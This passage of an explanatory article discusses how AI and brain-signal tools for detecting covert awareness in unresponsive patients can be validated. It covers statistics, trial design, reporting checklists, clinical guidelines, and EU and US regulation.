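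The surrogate should therefore answer first, and the program should then show the passages it based its prediction on. A forgotten email about a dying friend could help a family more than a percentage, because relatives can judge whether the patient meant it. People could also record in advance whether they want anyone to use such a program and which of their messages it may read.

A hospital should not control both the forecast of a patient's recovery and the prediction of the patient's wishes. If one system predicted that a man would not recover and another predicted that he would have refused treatment, his wife could not check either prediction, and the hospital might save money if she accepted them.

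## Testing a tool when awareness cannot be checked directly

Families cannot check a hospital's software themselves, so they depend on whoever tested it. Developers normally test a diagnostic tool against a reference standard, an independent measure of the truth. For example, they can compare a program's readings of mammograms with what a pathologist finds in the tissue. Nobody has such a measure for awareness in patients who cannot report it. The CRS-R cannot fill this role because it records behaviour, and these tools are meant to find patients whose behaviour is misleading. According to *Point-of-care brain injury evaluation of conscious awareness*, a paper on a portable EEG test, the lack of a reference standard makes a new tool very difficult to validate.

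Developers can still test a good deal, because only one of the claims they might make requires a measure of awareness.

| Claim about the tool | What would test it |
|---|---|
| The brain signal differs between commands | Recordings with and without commands |
| The patient is responding to the commands | People known to be responding, and controls for automatic reactions |
| The patient is aware | No direct test; only indirect evidence |
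| Using the tool helps patients | A randomised trial |

For the second and third claims, researchers have five partial substitutes for a reference standard: people known to be responding, recordings made without commands, agreement between methods, later recovery, and later testimony.

### People known to be responding

Researchers can measure a test's sensitivity in patients who respond at the bedside. In the six-centre study by Bodien and colleagues, it was 38%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 48%. Some of the patients the test missed may not have been responsive when it was done. The bedside examination could take place up to a week before or after the brain test, and in about 30% of patients the two were more than a day apart. A short bedside examination immediately before and after each recording would reduce this problem.

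These patients also differ from the ones the tool is for, because they can move or speak. People with locked-in syndrome would be a useful second group. They cannot make the movement they are asked to attempt, so they produce few of the muscle signals that software might mistake for brain activity, and most can confirm with eye movements that they tried. But their injuries usually spare the cortex, so a test would probably detect awareness in a larger share of them than of aware patients with widespread brain damage.

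Trials in healthy volunteers show only whether a test can work at all, and the centres' earlier trials had just 5 to 16 volunteers. A test that detected awareness in all 5 could still miss it in up to 45% of healthy people, and one that detected it in all 16 could miss it in up to 17%.

### Recordings without commands

Recordings made without a command show how often an analysis wrongly classifies noise as a response, but not how often it detects an automatic reaction to the words of a command.

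Owen's team used a control in its fMRI work to check whether the brain activity was just a reflex to hearing certain keywords. Healthy volunteers heard the same keywords without being asked to imagine anything, and McDonough reports that their scans indicated it was not. Researchers cannot count on an unresponsive patient to ignore an instruction in the same way, but they could play commands in a language the patient never learned. A positive result would mean the test was detecting a response to sound rather than meaning. A negative result would not rule out an automatic reaction to meaning, which a command such as "do not open your hand" tests better.

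### Agreement between methods

A response is less likely to be a test error if two tests that work in different ways both find it. *Multiple tasks and neuroimaging modalities increase the likelihood of detecting covert awareness* describes a patient diagnosed as vegetative based on 21 CRS-R examinations over two years. The patient's fMRI scan showed the expected activity during both imagined movement and imagined navigation, and the EEG also changed during imagined movement (p = 0.018). Another patient, in the minimally conscious state plus, passed the EEG test (p = 0.004) but showed no significant activity on fMRI. Requiring both tests to be positive would have missed him.

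Agreement between two tests is misleading when both can make the same mistake. Suppose none of 100 patients is responding, and two EEG tests each give ten of them a positive result. If the tests err independently, only about one patient will be positive on both. Now suppose a faint muscle twitch occurs in eight of the patients whenever they hear a command, and triggers both tests. Each test still has ten false positives, but about eight patients are now positive on both. Kappa rises from 0 to about 0.78, which looks like good agreement, although nobody is responding.

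The shared error also changes what two positive results mean for one patient. Suppose the prior probability is 15% and each test independently detects 40% of responding patients. Two positive results then raise the probability to 74% if the false positives are independent, but to only 26% if they come from the twitch. EEG and fMRI differ more than two EEG tests do, but they can still share errors if both use the same spoken commands.

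The European guideline recommends combining clinical scales, EEG and functional imaging into a "composite reference standard". Farisco and colleagues agree in principle but say it is still an open question how to do this in practice. One danger is including the tool being tested in the composite. If the composite then counts a patient as conscious whenever any test is positive, the comparison can never reveal a false positive from the tool, because the tool's own positive result makes the composite positive. Researchers therefore have to leave the tool out of the standard they judge it by.

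Statisticians can also use latent class analysis to estimate error rates from the pattern of agreement between tests alone. Two tests are not enough, because their four possible combinations of results give only three independent proportions, and there are five unknowns: the share of patients who are responding, plus a sensitivity and a specificity for each test. Three tests give seven independent proportions and seven unknowns, so the equations usually have a solution. However, the method assumes that the tests err independently. If the same twitch caused a positive result on all three, the method would tend to count the twitching patients as responding.

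### Later recovery

Patients who test positive tend to improve more. Gorenshtein, Leibovitch and Young pooled eight studies and found that these patients' CRS-R scores rose by 1.4 standard deviations more than those of other patients (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 2.37). This is useful for prognosis, but it does not show that the patients were aware when tested. Almost everyone under a general anaesthetic wakes up within hours, but that does not prove they were aware during the operation.

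Test results can be linked with recovery even if the test detects only milder brain damage. The totals in the next table come from Claassen's 2019 study, but the split by severity of damage is hypothetical.

| Brain damage | Positive test | Of these, recovered | Negative test | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder, 30 patients | 14 | 7 | 16 | 8 |
| Severe, 70 patients | 2 | 0 | 68 | 4 |
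| All 100 patients | 16 | 7 (44%) | 84 | 12 (14%) |

Suppose half of patients with milder brain damage recover and few with severe damage do, whatever the test shows. If patients with milder damage test positive more often, a positive result can appear to triple the chance of recovery even though the test adds nothing once the damage is known. Researchers can check for this by comparing patients with similar injuries. If those who test positive still recover more often, the test adds prognostic information, though the reason might be something other than awareness.

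A patient's failure to recover is weak evidence that a positive result was wrong. Hawkins estimates that about 60% of patients with cognitive motor dissociation do not regain even partial independence. An aware patient can remain paralysed or die of an infection. Outcomes also depend on whether doctors withdrew treatment, so a negative result cannot be counted as correct if the patient died after withdrawal.

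### Testimony from recovered patients

Some recovered patients can describe what they experienced. Michael Young, a neurologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, has been interviewing people who recovered from covert awareness. McDonough reports that one man vividly remembered conversations from when nobody realised he was conscious, and that some of those memories still traumatise him. *Memory During the Presumed Vegetative State* (2020) describes another patient who had been completely unresponsive and diagnosed as vegetative, but later reported rich memories. These accounts are strong evidence that bedside examinations can miss awareness, but a few striking cases cannot show how often this happens.

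Memories can also be wrong. Relatives tell recovered patients what happened, and a patient may later remember the story as an experience. A method from surgery could help to distinguish real memories from such stories. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* describes a study of operations in which surgeons cool the body and stop the circulation. During the procedure, researchers presented images on a tablet and words through headphones. Survivors who had recovered well enough took part in a 45-minute interview. Staff first asked what they remembered, then showed them ten images in random order and asked whether they recognised any. To look for learning without conscious memory, staff also asked them to name the first three fruits that came to mind.

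Researchers could adapt this for unresponsive patients by playing three unusual words at each brain test and keeping them secret from relatives and ward staff. A recovered patient would later try to pick out the three words from a list of ten. Someone guessing would have a 1 in 120 chance of getting all three right. Using different words each day would also show which session the patient remembered.

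Patients who remember nothing may still have been aware, since brain injuries and sedatives both impair memory. Only a minority of patients recover enough to be interviewed, and they probably had milder injuries than the rest. Testimony can therefore show that a test missed an aware patient, but almost never that a positive result was wrong.

### Freezing the rule and splitting the data

Before any testing, the developers need to write down every step between the electrodes and the tool's output, including the wording of the commands, the removal of artefacts, the classifier's settings, the threshold, the number of runs and the conditions for returning no result. Changing any of these creates a new test with new error rates. Testing should then begin with the easy checks that expose the worst faults.

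Researchers can easily lose track of how many times a patient attempted a test. In the six-centre study, Bodien and colleagues used each patient's best performance on each method, and they acknowledge that they cannot determine how many poorer attempts this left out. Without that number, nobody can calculate how likely a patient was to pass by chance.

Developers should divide their data by patient, not by recording. Suppose 50 patients contribute 20 recordings each, and a program puts a random 80% of the recordings into the training set. Almost every patient will then have recordings in both the training set and the test set. A classifier can score well by learning to match each patient's EEG to that patient's label, which won't help it classify new patients. If developers train a classifier on only one patient, they need to hold back whole blocks of trials for testing instead.

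Researchers also need to keep test data separate when choosing which measurements to use. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* assesses studies with PROBAST, a tool for finding bias in prediction models, and checks whether researchers selected measurements or tuned settings before dividing the data into training and test sets. A study with no external test set counts as high-risk for that reason alone. Research on disorders of consciousness needs the same checks, but they cannot detect wrong bedside labels, because the errors would be present in both sets.

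### How many patients a false-call rate requires

Finding no false calls in 20 patients does not show that a test's false-call rate is low. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of no false calls in n patients would be 0.95^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. A study therefore needs at least 59 patients to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, and more if any false calls occur.

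| False calls observed | Patients needed to show a rate below 5% | Chance that a test with a true rate of 2% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| At most 1 | 93 | 44% |
| At most 2 | 124 | 55% |
| At most 3 | 153 | 63% |
| At most 6 | 234 | 81% |

The last column shows why 59 patients is a poor target. A good test whose true rate of false calls is 2% would fail a 59-patient study 70% of the time, because even one false call means failure. A developer who wants an 80% chance of success should plan for about 234 patients, or about 600 if the true rate is 3%.

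These numbers refer to patients, not recordings, because whatever causes a false call in one recording may cause it in others from the same person. If the rule allows seven runs, every patient needs seven. The patients should also resemble those the hospital will test. In the audit of published analyses, Claassen's method gave one false call among 38 patients with prolonged disorders of consciousness, but the true rate in such patients could still be as high as 12%.

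Measuring sensitivity requires a separate sample of known responders. If a test detects about 40% of them, it takes about 92 responders to estimate its sensitivity to within ten percentage points.

### Other hospitals, calibration and subgroups

Once a frozen rule works on new patients at the hospital that developed it, other hospitals should test it unchanged. The share of positive tests varied widely between centres in the six-centre study, so one hospital's results are a poor guide to another's. Testing at other hospitals is becoming a more practical concern. McDonough describes Massachusetts General Hospital's plan to have community hospitals make the recordings and send them to its specialists for interpretation. The specialists would need to know how the analysis performs on each hospital's equipment.

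A tool that reports probabilities also needs a calibration check. For recovery, researchers can compare its forecasts with outcomes, accounting for withdrawals. For responses to commands, they can mix recordings from known responders with recordings in which nobody gave a command. The tool's prior probability of a response has to match the proportion of recordings from responders, or a sound tool will look badly calibrated. For example, a tool with a prior of 15% will seem too pessimistic when half of the recordings come from responders. Every figure, including the calibration results, needs a confidence interval.

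A tool's average results can hide a group in which it fails. Developers should report results separately for patients with hearing loss or aphasia, patients who do not speak the language of the commands well, different levels of sedation and each cause of injury. Showing a false-call rate below 5% in five separate groups would take at least 295 patients, even if the tool made no false calls. Few hospitals have that many, so several would have to pool their data.

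Missed responses are the main concern in patients with aphasia or hearing loss. Researchers could test people who have the same impairment but no disorder of consciousness. If most of them failed, a negative result in an unresponsive patient with that impairment would be very weak evidence that the patient is unaware. In their 2025 intensive-care roadmap, Bodien and colleagues recommend that patients wear their usual hearing aids and glasses during bedside examinations. The same precaution is sensible for brain tests.

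Sedation is harder to handle because, according to the roadmap, there is no well-defined way to tell whether it is affecting an examination, and no guideline on how long to wait after reducing it. Developers should therefore record each drug, its dose and the time since the last dose. A label of "sedated" or "not sedated" would group a patient who had a strong sedative an hour ago with one who had it yesterday.

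### From silent running to a trial

The tool can then run alongside usual care, analysing recordings from new patients without showing staff the results. This stage shows how many recordings are usable on a busy ward, how long a result takes, and whether the false-call rate stays as low as in earlier tests. Staff can measure that rate by recording several minutes of rest before each session and analysing that recording as if someone had given commands.

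Running the tool without showing clinicians its results raises an ethical problem if it finds a strong response in a patient whose life support is about to end. The researchers should decide beforehand who will see such a result and what would justify interrupting the study. They also need to tell families about the arrangement when asking for consent.

The last stage is a randomised trial of what happens when staff use the tool. *The PALLI-AI Framework* (Mora-Delgado, Rivas Jiménez and Lojo-Cruz, 2026) cites a palliative care trial as a model. An AI tool that helped to identify hospital patients for palliative care raised the rate of consultations by 44% (95% confidence interval 11% to 92%), and patients in the AI group had fewer readmissions within 60 and 90 days. The trial measured the tool's effect on care rather than its accuracy. More consultations are not a benefit in themselves, so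 a trial for disorders of consciousness should also measure whether patients benefit.

A trial of the tool could randomise hospitals or wards and compare pain treatment, admission to rehabilitation, success in establishing communication, level of recovery, and whether care matched the patient's known wishes. Researchers can measure these outcomes without knowing which patients were aware. They should also count withdrawals of life-sustaining treatment after negative results. If withdrawals rose, the tool might be harming aware patients it had missed, even while helping those it detected.

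### What existing studies have done

Few published models have completed much of this testing. In *Can artificial intelligence improve the diagnosis and prognosis of disorders of consciousness?*, Bonanno, Cardile and colleagues (2025) searched for studies published from 2000 to 2024. They found 49,417 records, read 613 articles in full and included 21 studies. These covered 14,683 patients, most of them from a few large studies.

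| Studies | Patients | Average per study |
|---|---|---|
| 6 that did not specify the patients' state | 11,256 | 1,876 |
| 6 of patients in coma | 2,731 | 455 |
| 9 of patients in a vegetative or minimally conscious state | 696 | 77 |

The nine studies in the last row are the most relevant to detecting awareness in long-term patients. If 77 patients were split evenly, there would be about 38 in each state, too few to show a false-call rate below 5% even if no false calls occurred.

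Bonanno and colleagues do not state in the main text of their review how many of the 21 studies tested their models at another hospital. They describe at least ten that used cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly hold back part of their own data for testing. This is reasonable during development, but it cannot show that a model works elsewhere. The reviewers call for more prospective validation and find no consensus on which measurements are most reliable.

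One EEG model combined the votes of 100 classifiers to distinguish patients with a disorder of consciousness from people who were awake. Its reported accuracy was 98%, but this applied to only 35% of patients, apparently those on whom nearly all the classifiers agreed. Leaving the rest undecided may have been wise, but a hospital needs to know that about two patients in three would get no answer. The review also has flaws. For example, it included a study of children despite setting out to exclude such studies.

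### Reporting standards

Better reporting would at least let readers see which checks a developer skipped. In 2025, Young, Nagel and colleagues proposed minimum reporting standards for tests of covert consciousness and strategies for validating the tests. Their proposals address whether a test detects covert consciousness, so developers of software that forecasts recovery need further guidance.

TRIPOD+AI (2024) is the general guideline for reporting prediction models, including those based on machine learning. Related guidelines cover trial protocols (SPIRIT-AI), trial results (CONSORT-AI) and early use with patients (DECIDE-AI). Mora-Delgado and colleagues list what these guidelines already cover, such as a model's intended use, data, calibration and performance in different groups. These requirements are useful for recovery models and for classifiers that reproduce a bedside diagnosis.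 But a developer can report fully how examiners assigned the labels even if many of the labels are wrong.

PALLI-AI, the checklist that Mora-Delgado and colleagues published in September 2026, adds 22 items for AI in serious illness. Developers should state, for example, which errors their tool favours, how they prevent a pessimistic forecast from causing the death it predicts, and who is accountable for the tool's effects. The checklist also warns against software that replaces the patient's surrogate. Its warning about self-fulfilling forecasts applies wherever a decision influenced by the forecast could produce the predicted outcome, which is true of most models of death after brain injury.

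The checklist's creators tried it on four published studies, none of them about disorders of consciousness. Of the 73 applicable ratings, 10 were "reported", 32 "partially reported" and 31 "not reported". No study adequately reported a safeguard against self-fulfilling forecasts or a plan for monitoring the tool after release.

PALLI-AI omits much of what a test of hidden responses requires, including a false-call rate on recordings without commands, the number of repeated attempts, and a separate statement about awareness. It is an early proposal that three Spanish authors wrote without involving patients, relatives or developers, and they say that nobody should use it to score or rank tools. A developer in this field would need to combine it with TRIPOD+AI and standards specific to command tests.

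### What guidelines recommend

The American guideline of 2018 and the European guideline of 2020 agree much more about bedside examinations than about brain tests. According to *An innovative approach for the evaluation of prolonged disorders of consciousness*, both strongly recommend at least five examinations with a validated scale. The European guideline gives EEG and functional imaging a larger role than the American one.

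The 2025 roadmap is more cautious about using these tests now. It came from a meeting of 18 experts from seven countries, who wanted advice that intensive care units could follow whatever their resources. They recommend repeated, standardised bedside examinations, and note that short versions of the CRS-R take less than ten minutes. They say that EEG and fMRI tests of command-following are not standardised or validated for routine use, and that most hospitals lack the expertise to interpret them. The roadmap is expert advice and does not formally revise either guideline.

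Hawkins (2026), by contrast, says that many professional societies now recommend routine testing for cognitive motor dissociation. The two positions can be reconciled. A specialist centre that has measured its error rates can reasonably offer the test when a result might change a patient's care. A hospital that has never measured its false-call rate should first refer the patient to such a centre.

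### Medical-device law and the EU AI Act

In the European Union, software intended for diagnosis or prognosis is a medical device. It is in class IIa or higher if doctors use its output for diagnostic or treatment decisions, and in class III, the strictest, if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. A tool meant to inform the withdrawal of life support seems to belong in class III. Under certain conditions, hospitals may build and use some devices themselves without the usual certification. This exemption matters because research hospitals develop many of these tools.

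The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an outside body has to assess the device. Providers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep records and allow for human oversight. The act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until August 2028, so the date may have changed. The act does not define a reference standard for awareness, and a provider could meet the record-keeping duties with a classifier trained on wrong diagnoses.

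The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that analyses medical images or signals such as EEG for diagnosis, and an exemption for some decision-support software does not cover such analysis. The FDA clears many devices because they are substantially equivalent to an existing product, often without requiring a trial showing that patients benefit.

Bonanno and colleagues mention no regulatory authorisation for any of the models they reviewed, and the 2025 roadmap describes the detection of cognitive motor dissociation as largely confined to research. A hospital offered a commercial product should check its intended use in the FDA's public databases or the European database, EUDAMED. Authorisation for recording EEG or detecting seizures does not cover detecting awareness.
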